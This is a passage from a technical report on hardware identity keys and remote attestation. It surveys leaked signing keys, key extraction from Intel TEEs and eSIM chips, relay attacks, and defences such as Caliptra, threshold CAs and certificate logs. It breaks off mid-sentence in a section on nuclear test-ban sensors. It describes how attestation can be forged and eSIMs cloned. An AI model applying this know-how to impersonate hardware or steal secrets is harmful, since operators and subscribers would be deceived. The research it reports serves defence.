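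Binarly also set up a free website where anyone could test firmware. Of the 10,095 images uploaded by September 2024, 791 (7.8 percent) contained an untrusted key. Binarly (2024) gives 8.5 percent, apparently because it divided by the number of safe images. The affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines. In May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported finding no affected devices among that year's releases.

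PKfail does not reveal a TPM's endorsement key, but it can let a machine run an attacker's software while still reporting that Secure Boot is on. A verifier who checks only that setting will miss the attack. TPMs can also record which keys and software Secure Boot trusts, so a verifier who compares that record with the expected values may notice the change.

### NVIDIA's expired certificates

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and published two code-signing certificates with their private keys. NVIDIA had used them to sign Windows drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls hardware. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft makes an exception for some older certificates. Within days, security researchers found malware signed with them.

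These were software-signing keys, not chip identity keys, so nobody could use them to clone a GPU or create a new GPU identity. A malicious driver runs on the host computer, and the H100 was designed on the assumption that an attacker may control that computer.

Certificate expiry proved just as weak a safeguard. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) described 11 old programs for starting Linux that can be used to bypass Secure Boot. No key had leaked, and the certificate under which Microsoft signed the programs has since expired. But most systems still accepted the programs because nobody had specifically revoked them, according to SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026).

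### Leaks and forged signatures since 2025

Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their own brands, published two Boot Guard private keys inside a firmware update package. Binarly (2025) reports that it learned of this in March 2025 and found the keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package, but by October it had announced no remedy for the machines already sold (CERT/CC, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard*, 2025).

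Supermicro could face a similar problem. Binarly found that some of its servers use a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" to check the firmware of the small computer used to manage the server remotely. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and was as well protected as its production keys. Binarly agrees that the key has not leaked but doubts that it is as well protected, partly because only the production certificates appear to come from a hardware security module. Supermicro was still using the test key as of May 2025.

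A flaw in AMD processors had more direct consequences for attestation, although nobody stole a key. In February 2025 Google disclosed that it could forge microcode, the code that determines how a processor carries out instructions, for four generations of AMD chips. Matrosov and Pagani trace the flaw to an example key that AMD took from a published American standard. According to Google's notice, posted by Openwall (2025), an attacker with administrator rights could use forged microcode to compromise SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect cloud customers' data from whoever runs the server.

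AMD released updates, and customers can confirm the fix from the processor's attestation report. A customer who checks the report's signature but not its version numbers could still accept a report from an unpatched processor.

Around New Year 2026, someone allegedly leaked keys that Sony had burned into the PlayStation 5's main chip. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes them as useful for decrypting and studying the console's start-up code. Studying the code could help people find flaws in it, but the keys alone would not let them sign a replacement.

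For data-centre equipment, the Open Compute Project requires that owners or suppliers be able to revoke or replace the key that checks firmware. A chip with fuses can meet this requirement if the factory burns in the hashes of several keys and leaves a spare fuse to disable each one. If a key leaks, the vendor can then send an update that disables it and switches to another. But someone has to install the update, and an owner who wants to run altered firmware has good reason not to install it. A verifier would therefore need the chip's signed report to list the disabled keys, and would have to reject any chip that still accepted the leaked key.

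## Intel processors and eSIM chips: keys taken from finished devices

Identity keys can leak even when a manufacturer perfectly protects its factory and signing keys, because whoever owns a finished chip has years to extract its key. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from Intel server processors and from a certified eSIM chip, which stores phone subscriptions as software. Each key was unique to one device, but a single key was enough to deceive any verifier that accepted every device of that type.

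### What Intel's provisioning certification key vouches for

Many cloud customers rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the server's operator should not be able to read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the chip's operator from both the company that secures the chip and the customer whose data it processes. Intel offers SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

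Both depend on the same identity key, the provisioning certification key (PCK). It is in the middle of a chain:

1. Intel's certificate authority signs a certificate for the machine's PCK. The certificate contains an identifier for the machine and the security version of its firmware.
2. One Intel program inside the TEE uses the PCK to certify an attestation key that belongs to a second Intel program.
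3. The second program uses the attestation key to sign reports about the customer's software.

The PCK's certification is the verifier's only evidence that the attestation key belongs to Intel's own reporting program, running on a genuine processor. The verifier also compares the security version with Intel's current list, and the best result is "UpToDate".

Intel can certify these keys because a TEE's vendor knows either the key or the secret from which the chip derives it (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Servers with several processors also register with Intel as a single machine, according to *Intel® SGX and Intel® TDX services*, a copy of the company's interface documentation.

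In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that a government could legally compel them to hand some over, though the engineer calls this speculative. If it is right, an agency could obtain these keys without the kind of break-in GCHQ used when it went after SIM keys.

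### WireTap and TEE.fail

Two attacks, from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained keys from this chain. Both required physical access to the server.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Intel processors | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
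| Time to get a key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Key obtained | Attestation key | Provisioning certification key |
| Reports the key could forge | SGX | SGX and TDX |

The equipment was surprisingly cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* also describes readily available second-hand electronics.

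The TEE.fail experiments used fully updated machines. With a PCK from one of them, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign arbitrary SGX or TDX reports on a computer with no protection. The computer did not need an Intel processor, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged TDX report passed as "UpToDate" despite containing nonsensical software fingerprints. A careful verifier would have rejected those fingerprints, but a forger can just as easily insert the expected ones.

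Several blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join, wherever their machine is. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of one of these, Secret Network, and received a secret that its members share. They said an extracted key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data inside (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from the Secret network's own software and used it, rather than the PCK, to obtain the network's master key. All of the network's validators share that master key, so attacking one machine was enough, as with Keystone's wallets.

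The result for AMD was narrower. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail also extracts secrets from SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. But the secrets Chuang and colleagues describe taking were signing keys belonging to software in a protected virtual machine, not the key an AMD processor uses to prove its identity.

TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, although no Nvidia key leaked. Normally a protected virtual machine on the main processor fetches the GPU's report, and the customer relies on it to fetch the report from the GPU that will do the work. According to the Ars Technica article, Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without TEE protection,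 and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

### The vendors' reply

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Research papers commonly exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting AI models, excludes tampering with memory connections and physically swapping GPUs.

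The vendors had warned that TEEs do not fully protect against someone with physical access. But Intel had written in an earlier white paper on TDX that the technology "augments defense" against limited physical attacks on memory, including capturing its contents, but not against replaying old contents. A customer could reasonably have found this more reassuring than a statement that physical attacks were "out of scope".

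The exclusion makes sense when the servers are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the server operator.

The weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory, so an update cannot fix it. Intel's older PC version of SGX had stronger encryption but could protect only up to 512 MB of memory. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to 1 TB. Intel offers a stricter memory mode on its newer server processors, but recommends it against a related attack, Battering RAM. It also advises verifiers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

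### Vouching for the place as well as the chip

The later countermeasures mostly follow that advice. A trusted organisation states which machines are in its secure buildings, and the verifier accepts only those.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel |
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | AMD, at the provider's request | AMD |
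| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any they register |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |

In TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, the organisation reads each processor's identifier from a genuine report or certificate and signs a certificate for that identifier. The verifier performs the usual attestation and then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one the organisation signed, which adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker with a PCK stolen from another server fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier.

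Proof of Cloud keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags. This takes more work than TEE Anchor, but the verifier doesn't have to rely on a single owner's claim.

All four schemes move trust to whoever vouches for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, including those who tamper with them before delivery. On Intel machines, a factory reset partly addresses early tampering by changing the identifier used in ownership endorsements, so that reports forged under the old identity no longer match. But a dishonest owner can still sign an endorsement for a machine in any building.

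Locked rooms also don't stop attacks carried out entirely in software. In May 2026, Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described extracting the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors this way. The attacker needs full control of the server, including the ability to change its firmware. A dishonest operator has that control.

AMD had designed these chips so that a leak from old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the chip computes the secret for firmware version v by applying a hash function H repeatedly to the root secret:

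secret for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root secret

A thief with the secret for version 10 can apply H once more to get the secret for version 9, but cannot reverse H to get the one for version 11. Every version's secret is derived from the root secret, so whoever has the root secret can forge reports showing the latest firmware. Shen and Qin report that earlier extractions of the root secret required complex physical attacks.

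### One eSIM key and many phone operators

Once an eSIM chip has proved it is genuine, the operator's server sends it a profile encrypted for that chip. The profile contains the subscriber's Ki, other operator secrets and sometimes small programs. Operators trust chips from many manufacturers because the GSMA, the phone industry's association, runs a common certification scheme.

*eSIM security* describes how Security Explorations, a small Polish research lab, extracted the private identity key from a certified chip running software from the company Kigen. The attack required a sample chip and the keys for installing programs on it. Once the researchers had the identity key, they no longer needed the chip, because a program on an ordinary computer could answer in its place.

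With that one certificate, they downloaded profiles in readable form from AT&T, Vodafone, O2, Orange, China Mobile, T-Mobile and others, all for subscriptions they had bought themselves. The stolen key exposed secrets that operators expected tamper-resistant hardware to protect, even from the subscriber. Profiles already bound to other people's chips should have been out of reach, so the key did not give access to every subscriber's account.

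In July 2025 the researchers tested a copied profile from their own Orange Poland subscription by putting it on two chips in two phones. When they switched on the second phone, it took over the calls and text messages, and the first stopped receiving them without any visible warning. Text messages often carry login codes, and the researchers confirmed that a cloned eSIM could receive those for Gmail. Stolen Ki keys made in effect the same cloning possible with older SIM cards.

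Kigen replied in its bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) that an attacker needs physical access to the chip and publicly known keys. Those keys came with a standard profile for testing phones' radios, which also let someone install unverified programs. Kigen issued a software patch that blocks such installations, removed the keys from its test profiles by default, and contributed to TS.48 v7.0, a new version of the industry's test profile. It said most eSIM chips were not vulnerable.

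Security Explorations disputes this account. It blames flaws in Kigen's version of Java Card, the system that runs programs on these chips, and regards the test profile as just one way to load a program. The lab had reported similar flaws to Oracle, Java Card's owner, in 2019. It also believes that someone with an operator's keys could attack over the phone network, though it only simulated this. The demonstration fits the conditions Kigen described, but that doesn't prove an attacker needed the test profile.

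Outsiders have had difficulty checking the repair. Kigen told the lab it had patched millions of eSIMs, but it gives patches only to its customers. It offered to collect the researchers' cards and patch them itself. The patch also does not disable a key that someone has already copied. For that, the key's certificate must be revoked, and the lab did not know whether Kigen had revoked any certificates.

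Revoking one chip's certificate is easy. If Kigen suspected that thieves had copied keys from many chips, it could revoke the intermediate certificate authority above them, but it would then have to issue and install millions of new certificates. Waiting for the old certificates to expire would be impractical. One eSIM certificate the lab examined was valid for 100 years, and another, on a Giesecke & Devrient chip, was valid for 7,984 years.

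### The weakest genuine product

The researchers also tried their attack on the Giesecke & Devrient chip, but it did not work directly. This would not have protected an operator whose customers all used such chips, because its server would also send profiles to a Kigen chip. When a verifier accepts any genuine key, an attacker can choose which product to attack, so the whole system is only as secure as the least secure certified product.

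More products make this worse. Suppose a verifier accepts 20 models of chip, and each has an independent 5 percent chance that someone extracts a key from it within a year:

chance of at least one extraction = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

Even if 19 of the models were perfect, the 5 percent risk from the last one would remain. The makers of the other chips cannot reduce that risk, and an operator can do so only by rejecting the weak model, which also turns away the honest people who own one.

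In July 2025, Security Explorations counted 74 accredited sites that could create identities for eSIM chips. A dishonest worker at any of them might be able to create unauthorized identities without breaking a chip's security.

Verifiers could limit the damage by monitoring how each key is used. There is little reason for a single chip to collect subscriptions from operators across Europe, Asia and America within a short time, but the servers that the researchers used apparently did not detect this pattern. Only one operator, T-Mobile in the United States, asked for the chip's identifier before activation.

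The problem is also smaller when the verifier checks which unit is answering, not only whether it is genuine. An attacker with a key from the weakest chip can impersonate that chip but not a particular stronger one. Cloud customers often don't check which machine they have reached. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, studied connections that rely on a TEE's report in place of an ordinary website certificate and found that an attacker could divert them to a different server. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) states that the attack requires the attestation key of "any machine in the world". The customer then sees a valid report and sends its data to the wrong company.

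### Genuine answers from another machine

In a relay attack, a genuine chip elsewhere answers for another machine. This achieves a similar deception without extracting any chip's identity key. The borrowed Nvidia report in the TEE.fail work was genuine in that a real GPU had signed it.

Designers of encrypted connections try to prevent relaying by binding, which means putting a value from the connection into the signed report. If the report arrives on a different connection, the value should not match. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used a program that searches for flaws in security protocols to examine seven bindings made during connection setup, and found that none prevented relaying. The bound values included random numbers from the customer, the server's public key and combinations of these.

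Each protected virtual machine generates a temporary key pair for its connections, and the private half is the only secret the attacker needs. With it, he can sit between the customer and the genuine machine, pass on the genuine report and read what the customer sends, without learning the chip's identity key.

Sakurai assumes that temporary keys leak only through physical attacks, and concludes that proof that a machine is in a secure building would also prevent relaying. Sardar and colleagues point out that software flaws or poor random numbers could expose the keys too. They cite some recent AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though they do not claim that this broke any particular system. It seems safer to assume that keys can leak in these ways as well, since ordinary software generates them and the chip does not check how.

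The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and it received a public entry in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages among those affected. By September, Sardar and colleagues reported that one company, Privasys, had changed its design and an industry group had archived its software. They still considered Meta's system and one from Edgeless Systems vulnerable.

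Their remedy is to request the report after the connection is established and bind it to a secret that only the two ends share. Sardar knows of no attack on this method, but work on a formal proof continues. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting where the server's temporary key came from and holding back the customer's outgoing data until the check succeeds. Existing applications would not need to change.

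Both remedies protect a customer from someone who secretly sits in the middle of the connection. They are less useful to an inspector who wants to know whether a chip is in the room. The owner could forward the whole encrypted connection to a genuine chip elsewhere without reading or altering the traffic, and the report would still match the connection because that chip is at the other end. To rule this out, the inspector would have to control the cables or measure the delay.

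## Caliptra: an identity that does not rest on one factory secret

With most of the chips described so far, anyone who copied a chip's factory secret could impersonate that chip for as long as the chip lasted. Caliptra, an open design for data-centre chips, lets the owner add a second secret after delivery. If the owner does this properly, a copy of the factory secret is no longer enough to impersonate the chip.

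Caliptra is a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its first firmware. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now develops Caliptra, which began in the Open Compute Project. Chip makers add the published circuit and firmware to their own products and are supposed to leave both unmodified.

### From the fuses to the certificate

The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, has reached revision 2.1. It describes these steps on the production line:

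1. The factory burns a random seed into the chip's fuses. The chip can generate the seed, a machine outside can supply it, or the factory can combine random numbers from both.
2. When the chip powers up, its hardware decrypts the seed to get the unique device secret, computes the identity key pair from it and erases the secret. Software never sees it.
3. The factory's equipment asks the chip for a certificate request, which contains the public identity key.
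4. The provisioning CA, in a hardware security module connected to the line, signs the device certificate.

The key that decrypts the seed is part of the circuit. The specification calls it a "class" key, which suggests that all chips of one design share it. Reading a chip's fuses would reveal nothing useful without this key, but anyone who has it can decrypt every seed they obtain. CHIPS Alliance advises chip makers to consider whether anyone involved in injecting seeds could decrypt them or put the same seed into several chips.

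In Caliptra 1.0, an intruder between the chip and the provisioning CA could also replace the chip's certificate request with his own and obtain a valid certificate for his key. IBM's patent addressed the same problem for TPMs. Caliptra 2.0 protects the request against alteration. The specification does not cover the rest of the factory's security or attacks that open the chip's package.

The device certificate expires in the year 9999, and neither it nor the identity key can be renewed. CHIPS Alliance therefore designed Caliptra with the goal of making owners less dependent on the identity key.

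Caliptra prepares for the failure of an algorithm by supporting both elliptic-curve signatures on P-384 and the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. If the factory certifies both public keys at the start, verifiers can later stop accepting the elliptic-curve signatures without anyone having to send the chip back.

### Keys computed at each start

Caliptra follows the DICE scheme but uses more layers than the basic formula. In simplified form:

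identity key = KDF(device secret)

local key = KDF(device secret, field entropy)

first firmware key = KDF(local secret, H(first firmware), security state, owner's signing key)

running firmware key = KDF(first firmware secret, H(running firmware))

Field entropy is randomness that the owner adds. The chip computes the "local secret" and "first firmware secret" along with the key pairs of those layers. Each key signs the certificate for the next, so a verifier can follow the chain from the running firmware back to the provisioning CA.

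| Key | What changes it | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Nothing | The provisioning CA |
| Local key | New field entropy | The identity key |
| First firmware key | New first firmware, debugging access or a different owner | The local key |
| Running firmware key | Any of the above, or new running firmware | The first firmware key |

The running firmware receives its own key but not the keys above it. An attacker who takes over that firmware can copy its key, but repaired firmware will have a different one. Switching on debugging also changes the firmware keys, and the new certificate records that debugging is on.

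Caliptra firmware needs signatures from both the chip maker and the owner. If the chip's fuses contain a fingerprint of the owner's key, the chip refuses firmware that the owner has not signed. A thief in the position of someone who downloaded MSI's keys, with only the chip maker's signing key, could not run altered firmware on such a chip. This protects honest owners, but an owner who wanted to run altered firmware would already have one of the two keys.

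### Randomness from the owner

Suppose a factory worker kept a copy of chip 417's device secret. While the field-entropy fuses are blank, the worker can compute every key in the chain. When the chip arrives, its owner has it burn 256 random bits into those fuses. At the next start, the chip computes a new local key, which the worker can't find without guessing those bits. Guessing 256 bits is hopeless, and so is guessing 128 if the owner uses only one of the two slots.

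The owner then records the new public key and rejects any report whose chain does not lead back to it. This step is essential because the worker still has the identity key. He can generate a local key, sign a certificate for it with the identity key, and produce a chain that is valid all the way to the chip maker's root. CHIPS Alliance tells owners never to accept a new local key based on the identity key's signature unless the chip goes through enrolment again.

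The protection assumes that the chip was genuine and uncompromised when the owner enrolled it. If the owner enrols the chip over a network that the worker can tap, the worker can answer in its place and register his own local key. Checking the identity key would not expose him, because he has a copy. The owner needs other evidence, such as a direct cable to a chip that arrived in a sealed package. Even that would not reveal an added circuit that leaks the field entropy. The specification assumes that nobody can extract those bits after enrolment.

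The two slots hold 16 bytes each, and the fuses can be written only once. An owner who uses both leaves no free slot for a second-hand buyer, who has to trust that the previous owner kept no copy. A chip sent back for repair is also exposed, because someone could read both the factory's and the owner's fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), Microsoft engineers were due to present a way to refresh a chip's identity without a large store of fuses at the Open Compute Project's conference in October 2026.

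Owners do not have to add randomness. If the fuses stay blank, the chip still computes a local key, but anyone with the device secret can compute it too. The local certificate has no field recording whether the owner programmed the fuses, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the key is protected.

Who supplies the second secret also matters. OpenTitan, another open design for a root of trust, mixes an owner secret into its keys in much the same way, but *Identities and Root Keys* specifies that the chip's maker installs that secret when ownership changes. A maker who kept copies of both secrets could probably compute the owner's keys, so this arrangement separates successive owners better than it protects them from the maker.

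### Which chips contain Caliptra

Mains (2026), then head of the CHIPS Alliance, claimed in *CHIPS Alliance 2025* that Caliptra had seen "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but named no specific chips. The consultancy ABI Research likewise says cloud companies are increasingly embedding the design.

Most products identified as using Caliptra are chips that manage servers. ASPEED's AST2700, which lets operators control a server remotely, includes Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome. Axiado has built Caliptra into a server-control chip and demonstrated it with platforms based on two generations of AMD server processors, though the demonstration doesn't establish how many of the chips have shipped.

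It is less clear whether any AI accelerator contains Caliptra. NVIDIA belongs to the CHIPS Alliance and helped write the Open Compute Project's draft on device identity, but this does not show that its GPUs contain it. Buyers also have to trust the chip maker's claim that it built the design in correctly. The CHIPS Alliance was still exploring a certification programme when it published *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*.

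### Certificates from the owner or an inspector

Field entropy changes the chip's key. An owner can also change who vouches for that key by signing a certificate for it under their own CA. A Caliptra chip has separate slots for these certificates. By default, slot 0 is read-only and contains the chip maker's chain, slot 1 is unused, slot 2 is for the owner, and slot 3 is for a tenant who rents the machine.

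CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes how an owner fills a slot:

1. The owner checks the chip using the chip maker's certificates.
2. The owner sends a nonce and asks for a certificate request for the local key.
3. The chip returns the request in a report signed with its running firmware key.
4. The owner's CA checks the report and signs a certificate for the local key.
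5. The owner installs the certificate and uses it for later checks.

An inspector could do the same with a spare slot, or keep the certificate, since it is not secret. Using the slot is convenient because the chip can then send the right chain with each report.

An inspector's certificate, like a data-centre operator's own, helps if someone later compromises the chip maker's CA. It does not protect against a copied private key, because anyone with the copy can also use the certificate. If the inspector certified the factory-set identity key, a worker with the device secret could still impersonate the chip. Certifying the local key after adding fresh randomness prevents this.

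The choice of key also determines whether a firmware change invalidates the certificate. According to the Open Compute Project, a certificate for the first firmware key stops working as soon as the owner changes that firmware, because the chip then computes a different key. A tenant or inspector would learn of the change without maintaining a list of approved versions. But the certificate works again if the owner restores the old firmware, so an owner could run different firmware between inspections. A certificate for the local key stays valid after every firmware update, so the inspector has to check the firmware separately.

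The slots need their own protection, because an attacker could otherwise install false certificates, fill a slot to keep its rightful user out, or wear out the memory by rewriting it repeatedly. Caliptra gives the chip maker, owner and tenant separate credentials to protect the slots. For testing, it also has a publicly known credential that works in every slot until the chip enters its production state. The makers of many PCs shipped test keys by mistake, so an inspector would want to confirm first that the chip is in its production state.

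If the chip maker revokes a chip's certificate, the owner's certificate for the same chip stays valid until the owner revokes it too. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* therefore expects owners to keep a register matching the maker's certificates to their own.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the ConnectX-8 network card keeps its factory certificate chain in slot 0 and lets customers install their own chains in other slots, as BlueField-3 does. The Open Compute Project wants the signed certificate request added to version 1.5 of SPDM, the protocol that data centres use to query their devices. Until then, the request works through vendor-defined messages.

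### Splitting a CA's key among several parties

The provisioning CA can be protected by dividing its private key, so that no single person or company can sign alone. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. It hides the secret as the starting point of a line and gives each party one point on that line:

share for party x = secret + slope × x

Suppose the secret is 7, the random slope is 3, and all sums are modulo 11. Party 1 gets 10, party 2 gets 2 and party 3 gets 5. Any two parties can work out the line and recover the 7. One party alone learns nothing, because a line through its single point could start at any value. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of parties needed to three or more.

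Internet administrators use a related rule for the root key of the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses. At public signing ceremonies, at least three of seven appointed volunteers must bring their credentials before the hardware will use the key.

With Shamir's method, the parties have to reassemble the key on one computer to use it, and whoever runs that computer could copy it. With threshold signatures, each party uses its own share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without the whole key ever existing in one place.

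If a signature needs k of n parties, the arrangement has these limits:

parties needed to mint an identity = k

parties needed to block all signing = n − k + 1

If three of five parties must approve each identity, three would have to collude to mint a fraudulent one, and production stops only if three refuse. Requiring all five makes fraudulent minting harder but lets any one party stop production.

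A factory can use ceremonies for the root key, but the provisioning CA has to sign automatically because it certifies thousands of chips a day. The CA key could be split among separate companies, each running its own signing server. This would stop a thief who robbed one server, but if the servers approved every request from the production line, a dishonest worker could still get a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. To prevent that, each company would need its own evidence that the chip exists, such as a count taken on the factory floor. Splitting the CA key also does not protect against copied device secrets, which never pass through the CA.

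### Public logs of certificates

A public log makes false certificates visible, though it does not prevent them. Browsers already require one for websites, which is why eMudhra's guessable keys posed little danger to browser users. For chips, the manufacturer would add every device certificate to a public list, and verifiers would reject any certificate not on it.

The log condenses its entries into a single fingerprint by hashing them in pairs. For four certificates with the hashes h1 to h4:

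log fingerprint = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator sends the verifier h4 and H(h1, h2). The verifier computes h3, combines the values and compares the result with the log's published fingerprint. For a log of a million certificates, each proof needs about 20 hashes. Similar proofs show that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one, so the operator cannot delete an entry without detection.

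A thief with a provisioning CA key would then have to publish his forged identities, or verifiers would reject them. But someone would still have to recognise them as false. A company can search the logs of website certificates for any issued under its name that it never requested. A chip that does not exist has no owner to make that check, and its certificate looks like any other. Only an auditor with a reliable count of the chips would notice the extra entry.

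The operator could also show different logs to different verifiers. The verifiers can detect this if they can compare the logs' fingerprints over a channel the operator does not control. Like a key register, a log cannot reveal clones.

Chip makers may not want to publish their production figures, and none appears to run such a log for device certificates. The October conference programme included a related proposal from Microsoft and KonaSense for a public log of firmware packages. That log would help verifiers recognise unpublished firmware, but it would not help them detect identities invented for chips that were never made.

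### Keys from variations in the silicon

A physical unclonable function (PUF) takes a chip's secret from small differences that arise in manufacturing. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, and stored correction data compensates for the rest:

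key = KDF(corrected start-up pattern)

The factory does not have to inject a secret, and examining the fuses of a switched-off chip will not reveal one. Axiado uses a PUF in its version of Caliptra and says the PUF ensures each chip's DICE identity is unique.

A PUF's unique start-up pattern does not keep the key secret from the factory. If test equipment can read the pattern before the chip leaves, a dishonest worker can save it and compute the key later. The chip has to block that access from the beginning, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that it did. In this respect a PUF is no better than a random number generator inside the chip.

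Other PUFs answer challenges directly, without computing a key. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether their paths cross at one stage. The answer is 0 or 1, depending on which signal wins. The factory records some challenges and their answers, and a verifier later repeats a few of those challenges and checks the answers against the record. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for an attacker to record.

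The attacker doesn't need to record them all, because the answers follow a simple rule:

answer = sign of (w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + ... + w65 × c65)

The challenge determines c1 to c65, each of which is 1 or −1. Only the 65 delays, w1 to w65, are unknown, and every recorded answer gives some information about them. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to predict 95 percent of a simulated PUF's answers after seeing 640, and 99.9 percent after seeing 18,050. The computation with 18,050 answers took 0.6 seconds. When the answers of six such circuits were combined, the attack still succeeded in about 31 hours. The researchers later obtained similar results with measurements from manufactured chips.

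Modelling of this kind does not work against a memory PUF that only supplies a key, because the chip never reveals the pattern, but physical attacks can work. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory and used a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits, to make a second chip's memory produce the same pattern. This takes a well-equipped laboratory, but an attacker who only wants to impersonate the chip does not need the ion beam, because he can compute the key on an ordinary computer once he has the pattern and the correction data.

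## Nuclear test-ban sensors: key custody between states that distrust each other

A chip's owner can use Caliptra to add a secret that the factory never knew, but an inspector then has to trust the owner. Arms-control engineers faced a similar conflict in the early 1970s, when the United States was designing seismic sensors to stand on Soviet territory and check compliance with a proposed nuclear test ban. The United States needed to know that nobody had altered the data, while the Soviet Union needed to read everything the sensors sent, because the United States could otherwise have used them to spy.

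Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs US nuclear weapons, called this problem authentication without secrecy. He and his colleagues worked on it for nearly two decades.

### A shared secret, handed over late

Military practice at the time was to encrypt a message together with a secret code that proved its origin. This would have hidden the message from the host. In 1972, according to Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, he and two colleagues instead left the readings unencrypted and added a short check value:

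check value = MAC(secret key, readings)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value computed from a key and the whole message, so nobody without the key can produce the right value for altered readings. The host could inspect the readings as they were sent, but could not tell whether the check value hid a secret message. The host could have forged data if it had the key in advance, so the monitor handed over the key only after the transmission. The host then recomputed the check value to confirm that it contained no hidden message.

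To shorten the wait, the monitor could use a new key for each short block of data and release that key after about the time of a satellite round trip to the monitor. But the host could still check each block only after letting it go.

### A private key in the borehole

Public-key cryptography removed the wait. The United States would put a private key in the borehole with the sensor, in a package that would erase the key if anyone tampered with it. The Soviet Union and any interested third party would get the public key.

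The sensor would use the private key to encrypt its readings together with the station number, date, time and message number. This was an early form of signature. Anyone with the public key could decrypt the message, and the expected details would appear only if the sensor had produced it. The host could hold each message long enough to decrypt it, and block it if it contained anything besides the readings and these details.

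This satisfied the two states but not an outside judge. Suppose the sensor records an explosion and the monitor takes the record to the United Nations. The host can claim that the monitor, which made the private key, forged the record, and the monitor can't disprove this. Simmons thought this mattered only if the monitor had to persuade others, not if it meant to respond alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium.

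Giving the private key to the host instead would be worse, because the host could sign false readings that show no explosion and disown genuine readings. If a signed record of an explosion came out, the host could publish the key and claim that thieves had stolen it a month earlier. Outsiders could not then rule out forgery, because they could not tell a real theft from a deliberate leak.

### Three signing units in a chain

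Simmons first considered combining secrets from the host, the monitor and an arbiter into one key that none of them knew. He gave this up because of practical difficulties over whose equipment to trust. Instead, each party would build its own signing unit with its own private key, and the units would work one after another, for example:

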